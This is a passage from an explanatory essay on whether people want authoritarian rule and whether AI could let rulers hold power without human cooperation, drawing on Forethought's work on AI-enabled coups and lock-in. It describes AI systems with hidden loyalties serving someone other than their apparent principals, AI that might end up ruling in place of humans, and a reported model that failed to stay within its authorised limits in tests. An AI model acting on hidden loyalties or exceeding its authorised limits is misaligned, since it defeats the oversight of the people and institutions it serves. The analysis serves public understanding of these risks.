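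The prompts provide a more direct test, since only the last is plainly an order. *Obedience to Authority*, a different reference entry from FORRT's of the same title, describes a partial replication by Jerry Burger in which nobody in the baseline condition continued after hearing the order. But the experimenter gave it only to people who had already resisted the three earlier prompts, which weakens this evidence. In 2014, Haslam and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each participant only one of the prompts during an online task, which was to choose insulting words for increasingly likeable groups of people. Participants who received the order gave up soonest. The most effective prompt was that the experiment required them to continue.

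Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied recordings of interviews with Milgram's participants after the experiment. They found that many participants said they had trusted the experimenter not to let them cause serious harm, while relatively few mentioned any commitment to him. Haslam and Reicher, in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, argue that these answers support their theory of engaged followership. Hollander and Turowetz (2018) reply in *Multiple compliant processes* that participants complied for several reasons, and that the theory can't explain all of them. This seems right, since a person can trust a scientist to run a safe experiment without caring much about his research.

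Many participants later told Milgram that they were glad to have taken part. In *'Happy to have been of service'*, Haslam, Reicher and colleagues treat this as further evidence of engagement. But by then Milgram had told the participants that nobody was hurt and that the research was valuable, and people who have done something disturbing have reason to welcome such news.

The finding about orders may also be compatible with deference. Gibson (2018), in *Obedience without orders*, questions the usual assumption that obedience must be a response to a direct command. A participant who presses switch after switch without any prompting may already be deferring to what he thinks is expected of him in the laboratory. The dispute matters for predicting how officials will behave under a brutal government. But on either account, the participants had agreed to help a university for about an hour, and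 they believed that someone responsible was in control. Their behaviour shows how far people will go along with an authority they trust or hesitate to defy, but very little about whether they would choose to live under one.

### People who score high on authoritarianism

Perhaps only some people want a strong authority. In *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), Theodor Adorno, Else Frenkel-Brunswik, Daniel Levinson and Nevitt Sanford tried to identify them with a questionnaire called the F-scale (F for fascism). They asked mostly white, middle-class Californians whether they agreed, for example, that obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn. They also interviewed some people with very high or low scores, and traced the high scorers' attitudes to harsh and distant parents. They argued that a child of such parents can't express anger at them,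 so he idealises them and directs the anger at weaker groups.

The scale had a basic flaw, which was that agreeing with a statement always raised a person's score, so someone who tended to agree with whatever an interviewer read out would look like a fascist. Less educated people are more likely to agree in this way, which may explain part of the link the researchers found between education and authoritarianism. The interviewers also knew each person's score beforehand, so they could easily have found the unhappy childhoods they expected.

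The Canadian psychologist Bob Altemeyer fixed the first problem in his right-wing authoritarianism scale (1981) by wording about half of the items so that agreement lowered the score. The scale measures three attitudes that tend to occur together: submission to established authorities, aggression against people those authorities condemn, and attachment to conventional behaviour. "Right-wing" here means supporting the established order, whatever its politics. When researchers gave a version of the scale to Russians at the end of the Soviet period, high scorers tended to favour communist principles.

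A common version of the scale has twenty scored items and gives scores from 20 to 180, with a midpoint of 100. In *The Authoritarians* (2006), Altemeyer reported averages of about 75 for his students, 90 for their parents and 90 for a sample of a thousand Americans. The average person in each group therefore leaned slightly against authoritarian statements. Estimates of how many people score "high" depend on an arbitrary cut-off. Altemeyer often used the top quarter of a sample, which makes the share 25 per cent by definition. The polling firm Morning Consult applied one cut-off across countries in 2021 and counted 26 per cent of Americans as high scorers, compared with 13 per cent of Canadians and Australians.

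The scale also includes some of the attitudes it is meant to explain. Many items mention crime, religion or sexual morality, so a high score may show only that someone is a social conservative. Stanley Feldman and Karen Stenner therefore used questions about raising children, which don't mention politics. Respondents say which quality matters more in a child: independence or respect for elders, curiosity or good manners, self-reliance or obedience, being considerate or being well behaved. Stenner and Jonathan Haidt (2018) used a measure of this kind and classed about a third of white respondents across 29 democracies as authoritarian.

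In *Perceived Threat and Authoritarianism* (1997), Feldman and Stenner proposed that these people have a disposition that stays largely dormant until something threatens shared norms. They found that people who valued obedience in children were more intolerant than others mainly when they saw the country's politics as threatening, for example because they felt far from both parties. Losing a job did not have the same effect. Stenner later had people read invented news stories about splintering public opinion or untrustworthy political leaders. Those with the disposition became less tolerant, while those at the other end of the scale tended to become more tolerant.

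By contrast, Marc Hetherington and Elizabeth Suhay (2011) found that fear of terrorism mainly changed the views of Americans with low authoritarianism scores. When these people felt personally at risk, they became nearly as willing as high scorers to give up civil liberties. The two findings may concern different threats, since a bomb endangers everyone, while moral disagreement may bother only some. If so, fear of violence can produce support for harsh measures among people with no lasting preference for authority.

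The child-rearing questions have problems too. Black Americans tend to choose obedience more often than white Americans, but their answers predict their political views less well. Efrén Pérez and Hetherington (2014) argue that the questions don't measure the same thing in both groups. A Black parent may teach her son to obey because she fears what the police will do if he talks back.

Even where these measures work, they show a desire for authority that upholds one's own norms, which is different from wanting a ruler who can't be removed. People who want children to obey, or want the state to punish those who defy convention, may want order imposed mainly on others. Stenner's account implies that they will turn against leaders who betray their norms.

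### Answers to pollsters

In a 24-country survey by Pew Research Center (2024), a median of 26 per cent were open to a strong leader who makes decisions without interference from parliament or the courts. Majorities rejected the idea in all but five countries. A median of 77 per cent thought representative democracy was a good way to govern.

Medians hide large differences between countries. In Pew's 2017 survey of 38 countries, 55 per cent of Indians approved of rule by a strong leader, compared with 22 per cent of Americans, 9 per cent of Swedes and 6 per cent of Germans (BusinessMirror, 2017). But about three quarters of Indians also approved of representative democracy, so at least 30 per cent must have approved of both. They could do so because Pew asked about each system separately. They may also have seen no contradiction, since Pew's wording removes parliament and the courts as checks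 on the leader but leaves open whether voters could still dismiss the leader.

International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, asked people about a leader who "doesn't have to bother with parliament or elections". Favourable views outnumbered unfavourable ones in eight countries, especially India and Tanzania, according to its statement quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Faith In Democracy on the Decline*. This is better evidence that people are willing to give up a say in government, though the questions left out what such a leader would do or for how long.

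Respondents may also have a particular leader in mind. The AmericasBarometer survey asked Americans in 2021, 2023 and 2025 about having a strong leader who "bends the rules to get things done". Good Authority's *More Republicans now support "strong leaders" who "bend the rules"* (2026) reports that while Joe Biden was president, support rose a little among Democrats and fell among Republicans, until more Democrats than Republicans supported the idea. After Donald Trump returned to office, Republican support rose. If these answers reflected a lasting preference for authority, they would not change with the president's party. Many of these people presumably want their own side to win, and they might object if an opponent had the same powers. PsyPost's *Millions of Americans support arresting president's critics and suspending Congress, survey suggests* describes another American survey, from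 2025, which found that a third of adults would trade democracy for a leader who shared their values and interests.

Safety attracts wider support than strong leaders do. The World Values Survey of 2017 to 2022 made people choose whether freedom or security mattered more. *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026) reports that freedom was the more popular answer in only five of more than sixty countries. The paper also cites evidence that between a third and a half of Latin Americans would support a military coup in response to high crime. These answers fit Hobbes's account, but the question about freedom and security doesn't specify how much of one a person must give up to get the other.

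### The price of elections

Choice experiments try to measure how much people value democracy relative to other things they want. In *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023) showed about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States seven pairs of imaginary societies. A computer randomly varied whether each society had free elections, whether it had public health insurance, how equal and how rich it was, whether effort or connections mattered more for success, and what the respondent would earn there. Respondents chose one society from each pair and rated both.

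Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one added to a society's rating. Suppose elections add two points, and extra income equal to the national average adds one. Elections are then worth two average incomes, because a society without them would need to offer that much more income to earn the same rating. Measured this way, elections were worth an average of 168 per cent of the national average income in Brazil, 219 per cent in the United States and 236 per cent in France.

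About a fifth of respondents leaned against democracy, most of them weakly. By the researchers' estimates, about 75 per cent of people would prefer a society with elections to an otherwise identical one without them. A majority would choose the dictatorship only if it raised everyone's income by about 400 or 500 per cent. France was a partial exception, because a slight majority there would have accepted a dictatorship that offered public health insurance and rewarded effort over a democracy that did neither.

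These prices are inexact because no society in the experiment offered a respondent more than 1.25 times the average income. A price of two average incomes therefore assumes that people would value much larger gains at the same rate. The later experiment tested incomes up to about 2.8 times the average and found that extra money mattered less as incomes rose, so someone already well off would need a larger increase in income to accept the same trade.

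The 2026 experiment also added safety and covered eight countries. Respondents in urban China were willing to give up elections for extra income worth roughly a quarter to a third of the national monthly average, while those in Argentina wanted about twice the average. Estimates for the United States range from about one to three times the average in different parts of the paper, so the broad ranking is more reliable than any one figure. Free elections made respondents more likely to choose a society, by 8.9 percentage points in China, 10 in India, 14.6 in Singapore, about 25 in Mexico, South Africa and the United States, and 48.9 in Argentina.

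Respondents in all eight countries valued safety highly. In most countries, they would give up about 2 per cent of average monthly income for one more day in every hundred when people were not afraid to walk alone at night. At that rate, someone who values elections at 30 per cent of average income would trade them for fifteen more such days in every hundred. This supports the view that many people would accept an unelected government if it kept them safe. But it isn't evidence that they want a ruler for his own sake, because respondents in all eight countries also found a society more attractive if it had elections.

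The low Asian figures are also hard to interpret. Differences between countries accounted for more than half of the explained variation in how much individuals valued elections, but only about a quarter for income and safety. Culture might be responsible, as Adserà and colleagues suggest. Chinese respondents may also have adapted their preferences to a country that has never let them choose a national government, or hesitated to praise elections in an online survey. Choosing between bundles gave them some cover, since they could attribute their answer to the income or the health care, but they may still have felt unsafe. *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?* reports a similar experiment in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States, in which people consistently gave priority to living in a safe country with free elections. Both projects included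 India, so the ranking may depend on what researchers put in the bundles.

Voters look less committed to democratic rules when they choose between politicians. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between two candidates who differed in party, policies and attitude to those rules. Some candidates wanted to close polling stations in areas that favoured the other party, or to ignore unfavourable court rulings. Graham and Svolik estimated that only 3.5 per cent of voters would realistically punish such a candidate by voting against him. In a recent experiment by Erik Nisbet and Chloe Mortenson, Americans' financial interests often outweighed their support for democratic norms (Northwestern University, 2026).

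Adserà and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of experiment to the size of the violation. Closing a few polling stations is minor compared with abolishing elections, so people tolerate it to get a policy they like. A ruler who wants to become unremovable can exploit this by moving in small steps. Voters who would refuse to give up elections for twice the average income might still lose them this way, because each step is too minor to change their vote.

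People can also be wrong about what they would gain from authoritarian rule. Authoritarian governments tend to perform worse economically, according to *Where the Grass Seems Greener* (Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses two survey experiments with 11,377 respondents during Argentina's 2023 elections to study how mistaken beliefs about such governments affect political attitudes. A voter who backs a strongman because she expects him to make her richer may have no interest in being ruled.

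### Opinions that people hide

All these answers are harder to trust where criticism of the government is dangerous. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran explained preference falsification, or lying about what one wants, as a trade-off. A person who speaks honestly keeps her self-respect but may lose her job or freedom, so she lies when she expects the punishment to be worse than the discomfort of lying. Each lie also makes the government look more popular, which discourages others from speaking honestly. Kuran used this to explain why the collapse of communism in 1989 surprised even the people who brought it about. In a survey of East Germans a few months later, 76 per cent said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

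Researchers look for hidden opinions with list experiments. Suppose 80 per cent of people tell a pollster they support the president. The pollster then randomly divides a new sample into two groups. People in the first group see the names of three other politicians and say how many they support, but not which ones. Their average is 1.2. The second group sees the same three names plus the president's, and its average is 1.75. Random assignment should have made the groups alike, so the extra 0.55 must come from support for the president, which means about 55 per cent of people support him. The 25-point difference between 80 and 55 per cent is the pollster's estimate of how many people lied when asked directly.

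The method protects people only if their totals are ambiguous. Someone who supports all four politicians, or none of them, reveals her opinion of the president. Researchers try to avoid this by choosing politicians so that few people would support all of them or none of them.

In January 2015, Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach, Kyle Marquardt and Ora John Reuter measured support for Vladimir Putin by asking Russians how many politicians on a list they supported. Those who saw three other politicians supported 1.11 on average, while those who also saw Putin's name supported 1.92. The difference implies that 81 per cent supported him, compared with 86 per cent who said so when asked directly. The researchers concluded that his popularity was mostly real, although the list estimate's margin of error ran from 70 to 91 per cent.

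Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues found a larger gap when they returned to the subject in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023). Their list estimates were between 9 and 23 points below the direct answers in 2020 and 2021. In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 84 per cent of respondents said directly that they supported Putin, but the list estimate was 63 per cent. The difference could mean that about a fifth of Russians were hiding their opposition.

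However, the researchers also used lists to measure support for people whom Russians could safely criticise. In 2021, 56 per cent said directly that they supported Fidel Castro, but the list estimate was 34 per cent. For the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, the figures were 61 and 39 per cent. Russians had little reason to fake support for either man, so the lists must have produced estimates that were too low. This error, called artificial deflation, seems to occur because people undercount when a list gets longer. The list estimates for Putin are probably too low for the same reason, and Frye and colleagues think he was most likely about as popular as the polls suggested.

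The result for Alexei Navalny, an opposition leader who was in prison at the time, complicates their conclusion. His support was about 20 per cent on both measures. If the lists lowered his figure as well, more people supported him than admitted it. The evidence is therefore compatible with Putin being popular and opposition supporters being afraid to say whom they support.

For *Solid support or secret dissent?*, Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub surveyed 3,000 Russians online about the war in Ukraine. They found 68 per cent support when they asked directly, compared with 53 per cent in a list experiment. Artificial deflation could account for much of that gap too. Even the lower figure would be a majority, but supporting a war that state media promotes every night is different from wanting a president for life. Support for Putin also depends partly on how popular people think he is, because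 Russians become less supportive, apparently sincerely, when they learn that fewer people back him than they thought.

Fear seems to distort answers more in China. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, estimated that between 16 and 22 per cent of respondents hid their true opinions of the government, with more self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger people. Researchers found two larger gaps when they surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November, with samples matched to the census by age, gender, income and province. About 94 per cent said directly that they supported Xi Jinping, but the list estimates were between 65 and 70 per cent. More than 85 per cent said directly that China's system of government is best, compared with just over half in the list estimates.

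If the Chinese lists deflated answers as much as the Russian ones did, these gaps would shrink a great deal. In the same surveys, only 8 per cent of people who would not join a protest said, when asked why, that they feared the consequences, but nearly 40 per cent of respondents in the list experiment indicated that fear kept them from protesting. This difference is harder to dismiss, because undercounting would lower the list estimate. Careless answers could raise it, since random errors tend to push low estimates up towards 50 per cent, but the researchers had removed the fastest and slowest respondents and found similar results without those who seemed inattentive.

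Some people may give approved answers even when they aren't afraid. China Leadership Monitor notes a concern that Chinese respondents may treat a survey as a test with right and wrong answers, as they did when schools examined them on party ideology. A list experiment might not reveal their real views, since they could simply count the "correct" items. Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, propose using respondents' patterns of answers to sort them into true supporters, open critics and people who are pretending. But a careful liar and a sincere supporter can give identical answers, so the patterns can only suggest who is pretending.

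After all these corrections, at least half of the Chinese respondents still appear to support their government, so fear alone can't explain its support. Neither can a desire for unaccountable rule. People may approve of economic growth, believe what censored media tell them, or be unable to imagine an alternative without disorder.

### Telling preference from acquiescence

Behaviour that changes when nobody is watching is one sign of acquiescence. Milgram's participants gave weaker shocks when the experimenter left the room, and Chinese respondents who are more critical when their answers are anonymous were presumably not expressing a preference before. A second test would be to ask people who favour an unchecked leader whether they still would if their least favourite politician might get the job, randomly varying how likely that is. Anyone who wants strong authority for its own sake should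 accept some risk of getting a leader they dislike.

Researchers also need cases where a ruler's results change, and they would have to interview the same people before and after. If people support him because he reduced crime, their support should fall when crime returns. Someone who still wants him after he has failed at everything he promised, and who says so in private, comes closest to wanting the ruler himself rather than what he provides. But she might want him because she is used to him, so it would help to know whether people who moved abroad and lived under a different government came to agree with her.

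A secret ballot with a real chance of removing a ruler meets several of these conditions. In 1988, Augusto Pinochet's military government asked Chileans whether he should stay in office another eight years. The opposition could campaign on television and do its own count of the votes, and 56 per cent voted against him. His fifteen years in power had clearly rested partly on acquiescence. But 44 per cent voted to keep him. Some of them may still have been afraid, but it is hard to believe that all of them were.

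El Salvador is stronger evidence that people will give up protections for safety. President Nayib Bukele suspended several constitutional rights in 2022 and jailed more than 70,000 people in a campaign against gangs. Murders fell steeply, and in 2024 voters re-elected him with about 85 per cent of the vote, even though the constitution had long barred a second consecutive term. In 2025 his party's legislators abolished presidential term limits without a referendum.

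## The view that AI will let rulers keep control without public cooperation

When President Bukele jailed more than 70,000 people, soldiers and police made the arrests, and guards and clerks ran the prisons. Every ruler, even one whom nearly everyone hates, depends on other people to do such work, and those people can stop doing it. Some writers on AI think that this dependence has been the main limit on what rulers can do, and that AI may remove it.

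People who hold this view argue that rulers need soldiers, police, officials and workers, so they have to avoid giving orders that too many of them would refuse. If AI systems could do the same jobs, a ruler could stay in control even when people refused. If AI also helped him find opponents early and discourage everyone else, few people would manage to refuse together. He would then have little to fear from a revolt or a coup, and might stay in power indefinitely. There is good historical evidence that rulers need help, but the later steps of the argument depend on machines that nobody has built yet.

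### Borrowed eyes and hands

Étienne de La Boétie wrote *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* in France around 1550 to ask why a million people obey one man who treats them badly. He argued that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so his subjects must supply the eyes that spy on them and the hands that beat them. He concluded that if they stop serving the tyrant, he will fall without being attacked, like a statue that has lost its pedestal.

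This advice overlooks the problem of the students and their professor, since whoever stops serving first may be the only one to stop. Later in the essay, La Boétie gives a better account of why people go on serving. Five or six men advise the tyrant and share his plunder. Six hundred people profit under them, and six thousand more under those six hundred govern the provinces and handle the money. Many others have some small favour to lose, so a very large number of people have a reason to keep the tyrant in power. But his helpers can also kill him. La Boétie thought that guards had killed more Roman emperors than they had saved, and that favourites often killed a tyrant before he could turn on them, because they knew how little his friendship was worth.

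Hume applied the point to armies in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that every government, even the most despotic, rests on opinion, because the many always have more force than the few who govern them. A sultan of Egypt could drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, but he had to lead his soldiers "like men, by their opinion".

Hume argued that fear of the sultan himself can't fully explain why his soldiers obey, because one man's own strength frightens only the people within his reach. A soldier who fears the sultan is afraid of the other soldiers, because he expects them to carry out the sultan's orders. Fear can greatly extend a ruler's power, but only if some people obey him for another reason or everyone believes that the others will obey.

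That argument would fail for a sultan who owned ten thousand armed robots. His own force would reach as far as the robots could travel. He wouldn't have to pay them or convince them that he had a right to rule, and they wouldn't have relatives in the villages he sent them to burn.

### How dictators have lost power

Modern records support La Boétie's suspicion of the tyrant's inner circle. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik studied 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left through a regular process such as an election or hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of them fell. Insiders from the leader's own circle, government or security forces removed 205 (68 per cent). Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins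 killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

Insiders also mattered in some of the uprisings. In December 1989, a crowd of about 100,000 at an official rally in Bucharest turned on the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and he ordered the security forces to disperse it. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and soon afterwards he was dead. The crowd gave the soldiers a reason to choose sides, but Ceaușescu might have survived if they had kept shooting.

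These figures are limited evidence of what restrains rulers. Svolik counted leaders, and a regime can easily outlive its leader. When Leonid Brezhnev and his allies removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, the Communist Party stayed in charge for another 27 years. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) recorded the end of each autocratic regime between 1946 and 2010 separately from changes of leader, because people living under a dictatorship may gain nothing from a change at the top. A list of fallen dictators also cannot show how often a surviving one dropped a plan because he doubted that his generals would carry it out. Such restraint is probably common, but it leaves little evidence.

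Some dictators have escaped their allies' control without AI. According to Svolik, allies can stop a dictator from taking more power only by threatening to replace him. They are often unsure whether a rebellion would succeed, so they may let him gain power step by step until he is too strong to challenge. Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi all reached this position. None of them was removed by his inner circle. Stalin died after a stroke, a foreign army removed Saddam, and an uprising removed Gaddafi. Svolik considers such rulers rare because most allies rebel before it is too late. AI could make them more common by letting a dictator do without his allies before they decide to act.

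### If machines did the work

Suppose, using La Boétie's numbers, that a ruler has six close allies, six hundred senior officials and six thousand soldiers, police and clerks. He buys AI systems that read reports, monitor camera feeds and process arrests, and dismisses five thousand people at the bottom. They include the police clerk who used to lose a file on purpose and the officer who warned a neighbour that a raid was coming. Ordinary people now have fewer chances to obstruct the government, and crowds have fewer soldiers to win over.

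But the six are still there, and each now controls more of the state. Judging by Svolik's figures, these insiders are the people most likely to remove the ruler. Partial automation could therefore protect him from the public without making him any safer from them. To be safe from everyone, he would need machines that could replace both the insiders and the people who maintain the machines.

Workers have another kind of power, because a government needs the taxes they pay and the goods they make. A general strike can bring down a ruler whose soldiers are still loyal. If AI systems and robots could keep power stations and factories running, a strike would mostly hurt the strikers. AI might also reduce the state's need for workers' taxes. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens than those that rely on taxing them, and the same might be true of a government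 that could live on taxes from a few AI companies.

### Finding opponents before they organise

A ruler who still relies on human police could also use AI to stop opposition from forming. Most people who dislike him will wait for others to protest first, so a government that can identify and stop the few who would go first may keep the rest from protesting.

Secret police have long tried to keep rulers in power without public cooperation, but they needed a great many people to do it. East Germany's Stasi had about 90,000 employees by 1989, and well over 150,000 informers. People had to read the letters and listen to the calls, so most conversations went unheard, and a listener could choose not to report what they heard. Software can search everyone's messages and movements for much less money, without relying on staff who might protect a friend. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable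 totalitarianism*, written for people choosing a career, surveillance could make it nearly impossible to build a resistance movement, and better lie detection could expose people who hide their views. However, predicting who will rebel is much harder than recording what everyone does, and prediction may improve more slowly than surveillance.

Persuasion could make up for some missed threats. AI could fill the news and social media with invented supporters of the ruler, which would strengthen the preference falsification that Kuran described. The appearance of support could also discourage coups, since officers tend to join the side they expect to win.

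This part of the argument depends on much less advanced technology than replacing an army would. The same technology could also help a ruler control his generals, if he watches them as closely as he watches everyone else.

### Coups with few human supporters

The most detailed version of the argument is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They examine how one person or a small group might use AI to seize a state, and they think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to do so.

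They assume AI far more capable than anything that existed when they wrote, able to surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and to control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers. They note that people disagree widely about whether and when this will happen, but that many researchers and industry leaders consider it plausible within five or ten years. They consider the number of AI systems as important as their skill. They estimate that if AI systems were as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a company could run millions or even billions of copies, none of which would need to sleep.

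The authors see three ways a small group could use AI of this kind to do without human supporters. One is that an institution's leader might get an AI workforce loyal to him alone. They don't expect this to happen by default, since there will be pressure to make government and military systems obey the law. But a president has real authority over the armed forces and can argue that their machines should obey him as commander-in-chief. Designers might tell the machines to follow both the law and the president without settling what happens when the two conflict. It is also hard to write a good rule for a constitutional crisis, when a court and a president each claim the law is on their side. In a war, a government might deploy the machines before anyone had settled these questions.

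An AI system might also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while serving someone else. The report considers an executive at an AI company the most likely person to arrange this, because he would have the most control over how the company builds its systems. In 2025, the report judged that nobody could easily do this to a prominent system unnoticed. It warns that this may become easier if AI takes over the work of developing AI and fewer people see how it is done. It doesn't treat that outcome as certain, because methods of detection should improve too.

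Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. If everyone had them, rival groups could keep each other in check. But rising costs may leave only one or two companies able to compete, or a government may merge the companies' efforts into a single project. Within each company, access may narrow as the systems become more dangerous and fewer staff are needed to build them. The people left with access could use the systems' advice and technical skill to make machines elsewhere loyal to them, openly or secretly.

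The report argues that established democracies are vulnerable too. They rarely suffer military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be. An officer who wants to seize the capital needs troops to help him, and most would refuse or report him. That protection depends on the soldiers being human, and a coup wouldn't require a fully automated army to get around it. A few battalions have been enough in the past when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening.

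An elected leader could also use AI to entrench his power gradually, without a coup. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could investigate every opponent's taxes and minor offences while ignoring those of his friends. If he replaced the staff of the electoral commission with software that follows his orders, nobody there would be left to object. This route fits the choice experiments' finding that voters tend to overlook small violations by politicians they otherwise like.

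Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He worries that a government could use autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice to do things that human soldiers and officials would refuse to do. He also counts AI companies among the possible threats. He has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will be powerful, but no obvious one in warning them about companies like his.

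### What exists in late 2026

AI's hacking ability has come closest to the level that Forethought assumed. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on the company's own scale. Persuasion has also advanced quickly. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Persuading people to donate is very different from persuading them to accept a coup, but the study did compare AI with experts, which is the standard the argument requires.

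AI also does a growing share of AI research, though people still direct it. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its staff still set the priorities. A company leader who wanted to develop a powerful system in secret would need many staff to cooperate or ignore it.

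Machines that could replace soldiers and guards are much further off. Drones have done much of the killing in Ukraine, but people build, launch and repair them, and no army has robots that can search a city or guard a prison without human help. No government has shown that AI can run a ministry alone, either.

Current AI systems also do not obey reliably. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. A ruler who replaced his guards with AI would need far more reliability than a company needs to sell software, because a single failure could kill him.

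OpenAI's handling of Astra's hacking skills shows how exclusive access can come about without anyone planning a coup. According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, an Axios report from September 2026, the company decided to give only a small group of testers the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. This is a sensible precaution, since a system that can break into well-defended computers would be as useful to a criminal attacking a hospital as to the engineers protecting it. But the restriction also lets the few people with full access do things that the rest of society can't match.

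Forethought predicted this pattern in 2025. It argued that companies would hold back their most dangerous capabilities for safety reasons, and that chief executives and heads of state would be best placed to demand exceptions for themselves. Nothing suggests that anyone has misused Astra in this way. OpenAI has said it plans to widen access, and it has close competitors. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same overall score in early September, although an overall score is a poor guide to hacking skill.

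A lead of a few months is therefore unlikely to let anyone take over a country today. It would matter more if AI began to improve itself rapidly, because a company a few months ahead of its rivals could then have a lead equal to years of progress at today's pace. The number of people with access also matters less than whether any of them can use the system alone. For example, twenty testers at different organisations who can see each other's work are much less dangerous than one executive whom nobody monitors.

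### Could a ruler stay for ever?

Even a ruler who no longer fears protests or coups can lose a war, and he will eventually die. 80,000 Hours names three forces that have ended totalitarian regimes: outside enemies, internal resistance and problems of succession. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. A country with much better AI than its rivals might be able to defeat them or frighten them into submission. But that would help only the leading country, and a dictator with worse AI than his rivals would be in more danger from abroad than he is now.

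In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) gave particular attention to succession. He had argued in a preview on the website Econlib (2005) that as long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian state will fall behind them if it keeps its future leaders ignorant of the outside world. If it lets them learn, they may stop believing in the system, and one of them may reform it when he takes over. The Soviet Union collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Caplan concluded that the most dangerous technology would be one that solved the succession problem, and that the most dangerous political change would be a move towards world government, which would leave no rivals to fall behind.

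AI might solve it by taking the dictator's place. He could put an AI system in charge of the army and police and instruct it to pursue his aims after his death. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines whether such an arrangement could last. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

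They start with how an institution could preserve its goals. People pass on their values imperfectly, and written laws leave much open to interpretation. An institution could store a complete AI system that embodies its founder's goals, keep copies in many places, and correct any damaged data by comparing the copies. It could then consult a copy in situations the founder never imagined.

An AI system's goals may change as it learns from experience, so preserving the data isn't enough. The authors suggest that the institution could start a fresh copy of the original for important decisions, give it only the information it needs, and have several copies vote. If some line of thought kept changing the copies' goals, the institution could forbid them to pursue it. At the extreme, it might stop philosophy or even all technological progress.

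An institution like this would still have to survive attacks. The authors think that if it already dominated the world's economy and armed forces, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them building rival institutions or weapons of mass destruction. They conclude that it could feasibly last for millions of years, but they say little about how likely anyone is to try it. The same methods could also protect a democracy or a ban on terrible weapons.

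The claim that this control would be permanent is the weakest step in the argument. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he listed that claim among the weakest points of his own case. Permanent control requires the earlier steps to succeed completely and to keep succeeding, and small risks add up over such long periods. A regime with only a 2 per cent chance of falling in any decade would have about an 87 per cent chance of falling within a thousand years.

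This kind of control also depends on solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that nobody has solved it. They suspect that people could with enough time and effort, and warn that if nobody does, AI systems might end up ruling in place of any human. A dictator would have an especially hard time checking a solution, because he could test his AI successor in thousands of simulations but never see how it behaved after his death. Comparing copies of the system can catch damaged data, but it can't reveal a mistake in the original instructions, because every copy would contain it.

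80,000 Hours roughly estimates the danger over the next century by multiplying three probabilities: a 25 per cent chance that technology will make lasting entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone will then try it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt will succeed. The result is about 0.3 per cent. The organisation says it is very unsure of all three numbers, and it ranks the problem somewhat below its highest priorities because the outcome needs "multiple unlikely steps".

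Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate covers ten times as long as the previous one, and a risk of 0.3 per cent in every century would come to about 3 per cent over a thousand years, so he was only somewhat more pessimistic. His figure fell to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not decrease and rose to 25 per cent if only one country was left, which suggests he thought the survival of independent rivals mattered more than almost anything a dictator could invent.

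The 5 per cent chance of success in the 80,000 Hours calculation may be too low. It partly reflects the organisation's expectation that the rest of the world would resist, and AI might make that resistance less effective. It also covers only attempts in which a ruler gains a decisive advantage over his rivals. The same article describes how the government of one large country could buy, copy or steal the technology and use it to control its own population. That government wouldn't have to conquer anyone or invent the technology first, and the article suggests that this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Such a regime could do terrible harm even if it didn't last for ever. If it survived for eighty years instead of thirty, many of its subjects would live their whole lives under it.

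## The view that AI will leave rulers exposed

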